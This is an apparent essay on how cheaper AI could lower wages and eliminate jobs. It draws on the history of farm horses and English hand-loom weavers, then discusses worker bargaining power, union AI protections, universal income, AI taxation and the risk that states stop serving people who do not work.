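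Olmstead and Rhode found this sequence in the American data. After inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. They estimated that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio of horse prices to the cost of raising horses cut the proportion of colts in the herd by about 7 to 9 percent. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) had typically fallen by the mid-1920s to less than a third of its level a decade before. By 1931 breeders were producing only about half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the herd. The average farm horse or mule was about nine years old in 1923 and more than 12 in 1935.

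Farms moved from horses to tractors faster than the number of horses suggests. From the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new pulling power that farms acquired each year, although most farms did not own a tractor until the 1950s.

Training new workers is the nearest human equivalent of breeding horses. Young people can stop entering a trade, or employers can stop hiring them, long before its existing members lose their jobs. Employment has lagged among young Americans in AI-exposed occupations, which would fit this pattern if AI is the cause.

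### Why horses lasted another forty years

Early tractors could plow, but they were too big and clumsy to work among growing crops. The McCormick-Deering Farmall, introduced in 1924, was the first that could, and it could also power the machines it towed. Rubber tires, which arrived in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms could not do without horses until the early 1940s. A 1915 book that recommended tractors, described in Gas Engine Magazine's *Tractors Get the Nod Over Horses in 1915*, still told farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs.

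Falling prices also kept horses competitive. A mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, and in the decades before 1920 horses and mules on farms and in towns ate the output of more than a quarter of American cropland. As the number of horses fell, more feed was left for the rest. Hay prices fell by half between 1910 and 1930, and horses became cheap to buy. Studies from the time often found that horses and tractors cost about the same. Olmstead and Rhode interpret this as a sign that horse prices had adjusted, not that farms would keep using horses.

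Cheap horses delayed tractors most in the South. In the region from Kentucky to Alabama, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of a horse had already halved in five years because northern farms and cities needed fewer. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in trade for tractors and shipped the horses to the southern market.

A reader of Tim H's essay asked why, on this account, a horse was no longer worth keeping in 1940, when it could plow as much as in 1910 and its feed was cheaper. Tim H tentatively answered that tractors reduced the cost of feed but not the other costs of a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. The Department of Agriculture's labor estimates imply that each animal took about 60 hours of care a year around 1920. A tractor needs hardly any care when it isn't working.

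People might not get the help from cheaper food that horses got, because tractors freed farmland and solar-powered AI could take it up.

### Leontief's comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief used horses to argue against the idea that displaced workers can always find other jobs. In a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that steam power replaced muscle but made the human mind more valuable, because somebody had to control the machines, whereas computers would replace the mind as well.

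Leontief also described a form of the subsistence crossover to explain why accepting lower pay would not save workers. Cutting a horse's oats could delay its replacement only for a while, because tractors kept improving and the oats could be cut only so far.

Leontief also applied the horse example to productivity statistics in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979). He divided a constant harvest by a shrinking number of horses, and the resulting "productivity" per horse kept rising as tractors replaced them. He used telephone operators as a human example. Several thousand had once handled a million long-distance calls, and thirty years later a few dozen did. Calls per operator would become infinite when the last one left. Rising output per worker, such as the 3 percent increase in revenue per worker in the Philippine outsourcing industry, can therefore occur both when workers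 become more valuable and when machines replace them.

The number of horses fell to match demand, and Leontief thought people had adjusted in a similar way by working fewer hours. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and few people minded because pay rose at the same time. The week then stopped getting shorter, so he expected the next round of displacement to appear as unemployment. But he thought people, unlike horses, could choose a different outcome because they can reason and vote.

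The unemployment he feared did not come. The US rate passed 10 percent in 1982 and has generally been far lower since. Tim H notes that most economists now scoff at the analogy, but he thinks they are too quick to do so. Anyone who predicted the end of the working horse at any time in the 600 years before 1900 would also have been wrong. A long record of surviving new machines is therefore weak evidence about a machine that can do everything, which undercuts Tabarrok's argument from two centuries of a steady labor share.

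### Are people different from horses?

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) answered readers who had raised the comparison with horses, giving three reasons to expect a better outcome for people.

One difference is that engines were better than horses by about the same margin at every task, so horses had nothing to specialize in, whereas AI's advantage over people is uneven. If AI is worth a thousand human programmers but only two human economists, people can do the economics. Tabarrok adds that AI is unlikely to substitute perfectly for people, since even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2.

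The history of the tractor does not fit this description, because for years tractors did some farm jobs well and others not at all. Olmstead and Rhode therefore call animals and early tractors imperfect substitutes. But even when a machine's advantage varies from job to job, a worker may not earn enough to live on. In Tim H's example, a horse can plow one acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day, while a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is ten times better at hauling but only five times better at plowing, so the horse should plow. Each acre it plows frees a fifth of the tractor's day, enough to haul 10 ton-miles. If the farmer earns less from that hauling than the horse costs to keep, keeping the horse loses money.

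The elasticity can also change. A farmer in 1920 could not have replaced all his horses with tractors at any price, but by 1945 he could. Today's estimates of how well AI substitutes for people may be out of date after a few generations of models. Tabarrok himself says he would worry if robots improved a lot while AI's intelligence stagnated, because that would close the gap between what machines do well and what they do badly without bringing much other growth.

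His second reason is that people can use new technology and horses can't. Farmers still earn a good living although food has become very cheap, because a farmer can drive a tractor. But technology made horses more productive too, as the canals show, for as long as it needed a horse. The tractor also reduced the number of workers farms needed, by about 1.7 million by 1960 according to Olmstead and Rhode's estimate, equal to 24 percent of everyone still employed on farms. Those who stayed became more productive with tractors, while those who left depended on finding other jobs. If an AI system needed no operator, no workers would stay on to use it, and all of them would depend on finding other jobs.

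Tabarrok's third reason is that people own the machines and spend the money. The income from mechanized farming went to goods that horses could not make, but he expects people to spend the gains from AI on things that people make. He writes that Google made research much cheaper and people spend the savings on restaurants and health care. This argument is stronger than the other two, but it applies to workers who own no machines only if enough services remain that AI can't provide or that customers want from a person.

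### The hand-loom weavers

English cotton hand-loom weavers could learn new skills and spend their wages, and they worked at home on inexpensive looms, but their pay still collapsed.

Hand-loom weavers benefited greatly from the first machines to affect them, which spun yarn. Spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). The yarn still had to be woven by hand, and weaving was easy to learn, so thousands of people took it up, including spinners whom the machines had displaced. In the trade's golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, before power looms spread, a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

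| Year | Weekly pay of a hand-loom weaver | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 20 shillings | 184,000 | Almost none |
| 1820 | 8¼ shillings | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 6¼ shillings | 240,000 | At least 100,000 (1833) |

Changes in prices did little to offset the fall in weavers' pay. On Robert Allen's price index, prices in the first half of the 1820s were only about a tenth higher than at the start of the century. Economic historians have argued over whether to use Allen's index or its main rival, Gregory Clark's, but Acemoglu and Johnson found that the weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820 on either one. By 1820 it was about a quarter of its golden-age level. Workers in cotton factories earned about 10 shillings a week throughout.

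In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income around 1800 could buy 100 pounds of flour or 142 pounds of oatmeal. By 1818–25 the amount of food it could buy had fallen by 63 percent, averaged over four foods. If the amounts of flour and oatmeal each fell by that much, a family of six living on one such income would have had about 1,400 kilocalories per person per day if they spent it all on flour, or about 2,100 if they spent it all on oatmeal. The barest historical budget allows about 1,940, and the family also had to pay for rent, fuel and clothes. By this rough reckoning, one weaver's wage no longer covered a family's subsistence, and it fell by another quarter in the 1820s.

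### Pay fell before the machines took over

Power looms can't explain most of the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay before 1820. At the start of the century they were hardly faster than hand looms. If each of the 14,150 in use in 1820 did the work of two weavers, they replaced about 28,000 people, but the number of hand-loom weavers had grown by 56,000 since 1806. Much of the early fall probably came from too many people working in a trade that anyone could enter. Power looms became decisive after 1820. By the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast as hand looms, and a boy minding two of them could produce up to 15 times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

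Low pay then allowed hand weaving to continue, just as cheap horses kept animal power in use on southern farms. In 1839 the investigator Symons, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, reported that power looms could already make many of the fabrics still woven by hand, and that hand weavers kept this work only because their wages were so low. Wages thus fell toward subsistence while hundreds of thousands of people were still weaving by hand, and their acceptance of those wages slowed the spread of power looms.

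Few weavers had a better job to move to. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and no other industry nearby was booming. Some weavers disliked the factories, which paid more by then but supervised workers closely. Many worked longer hours instead, perhaps 14 to 16 a day, six days a week, by the 1830s. Some cottage weavers also farmed a little land. In April 1826, when food prices were high and wages low, weavers in east Lancashire rose up for four days against what The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* describes as a real threat of mass starvation.

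Some weavers lost more than others. In the woollen trade of the West of England, mill owners who ran hand looms in their own sheds apparently moved their weavers to power looms as they bought the new machines. Age mattered too. A report from 1840 describes old weavers with failing sight who were too weak to throw the shuttle and had no one to help them because their children had married and moved away. The remaining weavers were growing old, like the horses left after 1920. The children could leave because cotton factories of every kind had been expanding since the 1820s.

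Ricardo was a member of Parliament during the worst of this and sat on its committee on poor relief. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. In 1821 he retracted that view in a new chapter of his *Principles*, and wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labour". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed his mind, though no known document proves it. Other historians believe he still expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labor in the long run.

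For the weavers, the long run lasted decades. Real wages across the British economy were largely flat until the 1820s and probably began to rise in the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later gains partly to new kinds of work, which began to appear with the railways and became widespread only after about 1850. They also stress that workers in the early decades had neither the vote nor the legal right to bargain together. *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living* (1990) finds no improvement in living standards in the cotton industry before the 1840s when hand-loom weavers are included in the average. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been about 60 by 1840.

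## What cheap AI does to workers' bargaining power

The hand-loom weavers had little say in their pay, because the law did not let them bargain together and few had other work to go to. Most workers today have more room to negotiate. It takes time and money for an employer to replace a worker and for a worker to find another job, so there is usually a range of wages that both would accept. The wage within that range depends on their bargaining power, and AI can weaken the worker's bargaining power before the employer has bought any AI.

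### How an alternative to the worker lowers her wage

Bargaining power comes largely from outside options, meaning what each side gets if they make no deal. A worker might have another job offer, savings or unemployment benefit, and these determine her reservation wage. An employer might leave the work undone, hire someone else or use AI. Economists usually write the negotiated wage as

w = b + β × (m − b)

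where b is the worker's reservation wage, m is the most that hiring her is worth to the employer, and β is the share of the gap between them that she wins. Without AI, m is the value of what she produces. With AI, it is either that value or the AI cost of the same work, including any checking, whichever is lower.

Suppose a worker produces $40 worth of output an hour, won't work for less than $12 and wins half of the gap:

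| AI cost of an hour of her work | Her wage | What the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | $26 | $14 |
| $30 | $21 | $19 |
| $20 | $16 | $24 |
| $14 | $13 | $27 |
| $10 | No job | $30, using AI |

When AI costs $20, she earns $10 less than before for exactly the same work, and the employer still doesn't use AI.

The $30 row is disputable because AI at that price costs more than the $26 she was earning, so the employer would lose money by switching. Some bargaining theorists argue that the threat to switch is therefore not credible, and that her pay would stay at $26 until AI cost less than that, then equal the cost of AI. On that view, she earns $20 when AI costs $20, instead of $16. Either way, her job ends when AI costs less than $12.

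A worker with a smaller share loses less when AI is cheap. Mengano estimated that French workers' share fell from around 40 percent in the mid-1990s to 20 percent in 2019. If β is 0.2, the worker in the example earns $17.60 without AI and $13.60 when AI costs $20, a loss of $4 instead of $10.

AI can also strengthen her position if it makes her more productive but can't work without her. If it raises her output from $40 to $50 an hour, her wage rises from $26 to $31. So far, few workers seem to be using this advantage to seek higher pay. In the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 14 percent of a group of optimistic workers said they had become more likely to ask for a raise since AI arrived in their industry, but that group was only 6 percent of the sample.

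### Why jobs can disappear before pay falls to subsistence

Bargaining fails once AI costs less than the reservation wage, because no wage then suits both sides. In the example, the reservation wage is $12 an hour, about 50 percent above the US poverty guideline of $7.98 per hour worked. Reservation wages in rich countries usually exceed subsistence cost because people have savings, relatives or state benefits to fall back on. If the cost of AI work falls fivefold a year, it drops from $12 to $7.98 in about three months. If it falls 1.7-fold a year, the drop takes about nine months.

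A person with no savings and no benefits might accept less than she can live on, since a little income is better than none. Reservation wages also depend on how people feel about their work. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and asked how much guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. Most would leave for their full salary, but a fifth of workers would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey.

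People who value work that much would probably accept low pay to keep it. If the worker in the example had a reservation wage of $6, she would still have a job when AI cost $10, but she would earn $8 an hour, roughly the cost of subsistence.

Fear of AI may also lower reservation wages. In Jacobs's survey, people who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would leave it for a lower salary than others would. The difference was two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Jacobs could not tell whether fear caused the difference, because pessimistic people might both expect automation and settle for less.

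Minimum wages also affect when a job ends. Suppose the law requires $15 an hour. When AI costs $16, a worker and her employer would have agreed on $14, so the law raises her pay by a dollar and she keeps her job. When AI costs $14, they would have agreed on $13, but the employer can't legally pay that and uses AI. The minimum wage keeps her pay from falling below $15 until AI costs less than that, but she then loses her job sooner than she would have without the law. There is some evidence that employers respond this way to older machines. Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that minimum wage increases speed up the adoption of industrial robots.

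For these reasons, cheap AI in a rich country may lead to job losses, with few people ever working for a wage below subsistence. Falling pay can slow these losses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which lowers wages and reduces what companies save by automating. Low pay kept hand-loom weaving going in the same way. But the paper concludes that this correction is inadequate, because workers whose pay has fallen close to the cost of AI can't buy much, and companies lose sales.

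Cheaper AI does not always destroy more jobs across a whole economy. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70 percent of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when AI cost the same as a person. The larger rise came entirely from companies hiring fewer people. Unemployment rose less with cheaper AI because it led companies to expand. As with call centers and the Jevons paradox, the result depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

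### Does the threat of automation lower pay by itself?

If the bargaining formula is right, pay should fall in jobs that a machine could do, even where nobody has installed one. *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) builds this idea into a model of the US economy. It assumes that a company with an unfilled vacancy can either look for a worker or pay to automate the job. The chance to automate later makes an unfilled vacancy more valuable, so the company can bargain for a lower wage. That chance also makes companies more willing to create vacancies, so in the model automation can hold down pay while raising employment.

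In *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, Leduc and Liu (2019) fitted their model to US data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. Labor's share of income in the business sector fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2018. They estimated that it would have been about 59.5 percent in 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average, which implies that automation explains about half of the fall. But their comparison removes both the growth in actual robots and the growing threat of them, so it does not measure the effect of the threat alone.

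*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) looked for the effect of the automation threat on wages, using a US government household survey and an index of how easily machines could do the work of each occupation. Workers in more automatable occupations earned less than similar workers in less automatable ones, even where the technology had not been adopted, and their pay rose less with experience. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. This fits the formula, because workers who have won a larger share lose more when the employer gains an alternative.

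Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimated that manufacturing workers in the average German plant received 79 cents of each extra euro they produced. He then tested whether employers kept more in districts more exposed to industrial robots between 1998 and 2018. To separate the effect of robots from that of local economic conditions, he predicted Germany's robot use from that of six other European countries. The average effect was close to zero and not statistically significant, but exposure increased employers' power over workers doing routine tasks in East Germany, where unions are weaker.

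Unions may both strengthen and weaken the threat of automation. They win workers a larger share, which gives them more to lose, but they can also stop an employer from carrying out the threat. German workers often have this second protection through elected works councils, which take part in many management decisions. Both studies are about earlier machines, though, and other differences between the occupations could explain Arnoud's result.

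*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) is the closest test for today's AI. It compares American office occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT, ranked by the share of their tasks that a language model could do or speed up. The comparison is between jobs within the same company and year, so a bad year for one company can't explain the results. By 2026, starting pay had fallen 10.8 percent in highly exposed jobs relative to jobs with little exposure, with no detectable loss of employment. Workers in exposed jobs also moved directly to another employer 28.8 percent less often.

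Fewer moves suggest that workers' alternatives have worsened, which lowers pay further. If AI costs $20 and the example worker's reservation wage falls from $12 to $10 because other employers also want fewer people, her pay drops from $16 to $15.

Pay seems to have fallen even where workers were not using AI much. In groups of jobs where no worker listed AI skills on a professional profile, the fall was a little over a third as large as in other groups. A threat effect would produce this pattern, but people can use AI without listing it. Azar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the cause is employers' greater bargaining power, lower demand for the work or pickier hiring. Their result from government wage data is also only about a quarter as large without their statistical weights. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*,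 research by the investment firm Apollo also found slower wage growth and no job losses, although other economists see little effect on the wider labor market so far.

### What a strike costs an employer that can use AI

A strike works by costing the employer more than a better offer would. In the example, the employer keeps $14 from each hour of work at a wage of $26, and loses all of it if the workers walk out and nobody replaces them. If AI could do the whole job for $20 an hour, the employer would keep $20 an hour during the strike and have no reason to settle. American law already lets employers permanently replace people who strike over pay, so AI would mainly make replacements quicker to find.

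If AI can do only a share s of the work, and that share is useful by itself, the strike costs the employer 14 − 20s dollars an hour. That is $4 if AI can do half the work, and nothing if it can do more than 70 percent. But if the rest of the work is indispensable, as giving injections is in a hospital where AI writes all the patient records, output stops and the employer loses the full $14 an hour, however much of the work AI can do.

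Workers therefore keep the most leverage where they do something essential that AI can't replace:

- **Licensed work.** The law may require a qualified person to do the work or take responsibility for it.
- **Physical presence.** Nurses, electricians and care workers have to be where the job is.
- **Tasks AI still gets wrong.** This includes checking its output, so a strike by the people who check AI's code also makes the AI harder to use.
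- **Customers who want a person.** An audience may refuse to watch an imitation of an actor.

Only the customers' preference is fairly safe from better technology. Governments can change licensing rules, and robots and models are improving at the rest.

New York's nurses have most of these advantages. In January 2026 they went on strike at three large private hospital systems, and the hospitals had to hire large numbers of temporary nurses during a bad flu season. About 10,500 nurses at two of the systems ratified contracts in February. The union said the contracts included raises of more than 12 percent over three years and protections on the use of AI (Marcelo and Peltz 2026, *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*). Another 4,200 nurses at the third system, NewYork-Presbyterian, turned down a similar proposal and stayed on strike, then reached a tentative deal with comparable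 raises and their first AI safeguards. The dispute was also about staffing and health benefits.

### What union contracts and laws have achieved

Journalists are in a weaker position because AI can draft articles, but they have won many contract clauses on AI. The NewsGuild, the main American journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts that mention AI, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). After management at the news site Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's agreement, reporters forced it into arbitration, and it withdrew the tools. This is one of the clearest cases of workers using a contract to reverse a decision to use AI.

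Other employers have refused to make commitments about AI. Staff at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, authorized five days of strikes and had used one when CJR, a journalism magazine, reported on the dispute. ProPublica's management said it was too soon to know how the tools would develop, and so to make guarantees in a contract lasting several years. At New York magazine, 97 percent of unionized journalists threatened to strike over issues that included protection against replacement by AI.

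Union contract terms on AI vary in strength. Workers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, won a clause requiring AI to support workers instead of replacing them, and management must notify the union and negotiate before introducing new tools. Hotline workers won protection against "unilateral" AI use after nine months of bargaining, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA Hotline Workers Win AI Protections*. That wording still lets the employer introduce AI if the union agrees. Their case matters because AI can already do part of the work of answering calls. UFCW reported that food service workers in New York, whose union it is the parent of, won AI protections and the largest raises in their unit's history after a dining hall opened with AI ordering kiosks.

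Hollywood's writers set an example in 2023, when they went on strike partly over AI. Under the resulting agreement, studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and can't require writers to use AI, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the writers' agreement did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts.

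These agreements have stopped particular uses of AI and given workers notice or a say. There is much less evidence that they have raised pay or saved jobs overall, and they have several weaknesses.

One limit of a contract that bans replacing workers with AI is that the company's competitors may not have signed one. The ban raises the example wage back to $26 because the company can no longer use AI instead. But if rival companies do the same work with AI for $20 an hour and cut their prices to match, an hour of the worker's output is worth only $20 and she can bargain for no more than $16. A contract protects pay best where competitors are bound by the same terms or customers care who did the work. The need to bind competitors is one reason unions in some European countries bargain for a whole industry at once.

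Contracts also last for years, while the cost of AI changes within months. If that cost falls fivefold each year, work that AI did for $100 an hour when the two sides signed a three-year contract would cost 80 cents an hour when it expired. Unions might do better to negotiate lasting rules now, while their members are still expensive to replace.

Most workers have no union to do this for them. Axios reports that unions represented 11.2 percent of American workers in 2025. They represented about 36 percent in education, training and library jobs but only 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance, so some of the work most exposed to AI has the least protection. Some workers resist on their own. Lichtenberg cites a survey of 2,400 office workers and executives in which 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and 30 percent of those cited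 fear of losing their job. But the survey counted pasting company information into unapproved AI tools as sabotage, so it probably overstates deliberate resistance.

Laws could cover everyone, but few directly limit replacing workers with AI. A 2021 Spanish law gives worker representatives the right to know the rules behind algorithms that affect hiring, working conditions and job retention. The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires information and human oversight for people who work through apps. Knowing how an algorithm works helps a union negotiate, but it does not stop an employer from using the algorithm. In the United States, some states have begun to regulate AI at work, while Congress has made little progress, according to Axios.

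Contracts also do little for people whom employers have not yet hired. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Managers expected to hire fewer workers when AI was available, and the reduction was significantly larger for entry-level workers than for experienced ones. These were stated intentions, and actual hiring may differ. If companies stop training beginners but still need experts to check AI's work, they could run short of experienced staff, and the remaining experts would be able to bargain for more.

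## Income and political power when wages cannot support people

Strikes and union contracts help people whose work an employer still wants. People whose work is worth less than their living costs can still live well if they have enough other income, as many pensioners do.

### Who has income without working

Few people own enough to live on the returns. If investments earn 4 percent a year, an American living alone needs $399,000 to have an income at the poverty guideline of $15,960. The poorest half of American households own only about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth, and the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of global wealth. In a country where prices are a third of American ones, living at the World Bank's extreme poverty line costs about $365 a year, so a person would need about $9,100 in investments. Few people in the poorest countries have that much.

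Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They point out that each person has only one brain, while a family can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on. If national income shifts from wages to capital, income inequality rises even if nobody's share of the capital changes.

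Rich countries spend on average about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social benefits, but in low-income countries only about one person in ten receives any cash benefit from the state. Most people there rely on relatives and often on a plot of land, and the land protects them from falling wages only as long as they can keep it.

The benefits themselves depend on wages, because rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mainly on pay. Taxes on company profits brought in only 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what AI could do to ordinary people's power.

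### Paying for a universal income

A universal income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Restrepo mentions it as one way to share the gains once most income goes to the owners of computing power. American output is roughly $90,000 per person a year, so paying every resident $15,960 a year would take about 18 percent of it. If AI doubled output, the same payments would take about 9 percent.

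Taxes on wages could not raise that much for long. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing tokens, uses a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a labor tax can raise:

s / (1 + ε × s)

where s is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut back on taxed work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and labor's share is 60 percent, the most a government can raise is 46 percent of national income, with a tax rate of 77 percent. If labor's share falls to 10 percent, the most it can raise is 9.5 percent, and it has to take 95 percent of people's pay to do so.

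Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, think consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces workers. The owners of AI companies would pay the tax when they spent their profits, but not when they reinvested them. If investment took 60 percent of output, a universal income that cost 18 percent of output would require a 45 percent tax on all consumption.

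In a later stage, AI systems might use so many of the economy's resources that human consumption becomes too small to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people value the present over the future. *Position* leaves this stage out because it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts.

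Growiec and colleagues favor taxing capital instead. In their model, production needs both physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Companies can copy software almost instantly but have to build hardware, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and its owners eventually receive nearly all income. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that redistribute this income, such as a universal income that rises with capital income, can reduce inequality for long.

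However, taxing capital can discourage investment. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax AI services that people buy for themselves but not AI that companies use in production. A family would pay the tax on an AI tutor, but a drug company would not pay it on the AI that designs its medicines.

A token tax would raise money directly from AI use. At $1 per million tokens, it would add 20 cents to the cost of a human-equivalent hour of work that uses 200,000 tokens and $10 to one that uses 10 million. Buyers would switch to models that use fewer tokens, or run open-weight models on their own computers, where the tax is harder to collect.

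Taxing AI can also protect wages by raising the limit that cheap computing power puts on them. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that such a tax becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs, which could happen soon.

### Owning the machines

Restrepo also raises the idea of treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. In October, a chip that costs 78 cents an hour to own and power rented for $2.74 an hour. If customers rented it around the clock at that price, it would earn about $17,000 a year after those costs but before buildings and staff. At that rate, one chip per person would cover an American's subsistence.

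That income would not last if companies kept building chips. Once a $30,000 chip earned only a 4 percent return, it would bring in $1,200 a year, and each person would need about 13 of them. Public computing power earns the most while chips are scarce, which is also when the ceiling on wages is highest.

Universal basic capital is a policy that gives people assets instead of a payment. Growiec and colleagues consider this and a universal income funded by capital taxes the most promising ways to keep inequality down. A government could buy the assets or collect them as tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes, which would make the public a part-owner of AI companies.

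People who own shares don't depend on a yearly budget vote for their income, but they can sell the shares in a bad year and be left with nothing. A public fund prevents this as long as politicians do not spend it. Norway has invested its oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. A 4 percent return would pay each Norwegian about $12,000 a year, three-quarters of the US poverty guideline.

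AI companies could also promise to give away profits above a certain level, an arrangement known as a windfall clause. Drago and Laine point to OpenAI as a reason not to rely on such promises. Its structure was supposed to distribute profits above a limit to the world, but by early 2025 the company was working to remove the limit.

### Countries with few AI companies

Foreign ownership makes all of this harder. Suppose wages are 10 percent of a country's output, and foreigners own two-thirds of the capital and AI that earn the rest. Of every $100 produced, $60 goes abroad. A 50 percent tax on residents' capital income raises $15, while the same tax on all capital income earned in the country raises $45. But a foreign company can move its data center across the border and keep selling its services from there. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within the country is the same whether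 the lost income goes to foreigners or to AI systems that control their own resources.

| Proposal | Source of money when wages are a small part of income | What a state with few AI companies needs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal income | Taxes on consumption, capital or AI services | A tax it can collect from foreign sellers, or foreign aid |
| Public computing power | Rent from chips the state owns | Money to buy chips and electricity to run them |
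| Broad capital ownership | Returns on shares and other assets | Savings or resource revenue to buy foreign shares |
| Tax on capital | Profits from chips, robots and buildings | Capital that cannot easily leave |
| Tax on AI use | Purchases of tokens or AI services | Cooperation from sellers abroad |

Consumption taxes are the most practical choice for such a state, because consumers remain in the country even if data centers move abroad. Many countries already tax foreign streaming services this way.

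The poorest countries would still struggle to fund such an income. Where output is $1,000 per person, paying everyone $365 a year would take 37 percent of output, and low-income countries typically collect less than 15 percent of output in tax. They would need money from the countries that own the AI, and no treaty requires those countries to pay.

### Why a state might stop serving people who do not work

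Every one of these policies needs a government that wants to carry it out. Drago and Laine argue that governments serve their people largely because they need them, and that AI could end the need. Their argument has six steps:

1. AI replaces people in nearly all work, starting with junior office jobs.
2. Income then comes from capital, land, energy and control of AI.
3. States and companies look after people who bring in money or can threaten their hold on power.
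4. Once the money comes from AI, educating people and keeping them healthy no longer pays.
5. A state that taxes AI heavily to support its people falls behind its rivals.
6. Most people come to depend on charity, and may get none.

The first step is a subsistence crossover, where AI labor costs less than a person needs to live on. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, or $5 an hour. That yearly cost is below the US poverty guideline. The second step follows if AI can do every kind of work, as Restrepo assumes.

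The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. People who no longer pay taxes can still vote and revolt, so a government would still have a reason to look after them. Drago and Laine reply that AI could make revolt hopeless, through cheap autonomous drones and surveillance that spots nearly every threat. They compare this with the Bronze Age, when bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it. Later, whole armies could be armed with iron, and inequality fell.

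The argument that rivalry between states would discourage them from supporting people weakens as output grows. Rich countries already spend a fifth of their income on social benefits while competing with one another. If output per person rose tenfold, a universal income at today's poverty guideline would cost less than 2 percent of output. Supporting people would remain expensive only if the price of food, land or energy rose sharply.

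### What oil states show

A rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its people. Drago and Laine use rentier states as a preview of an economy that relies on AI labor, because rulers of these states can get rich without an educated or productive population.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that autocrats in oil states share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

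Drago and Laine doubt that rulers who share money out of fear offer much hope, because those rulers can go back to repression and AI could remove the fear. They put more trust in democracy. A study they cite, by Masi and Ricciuti, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

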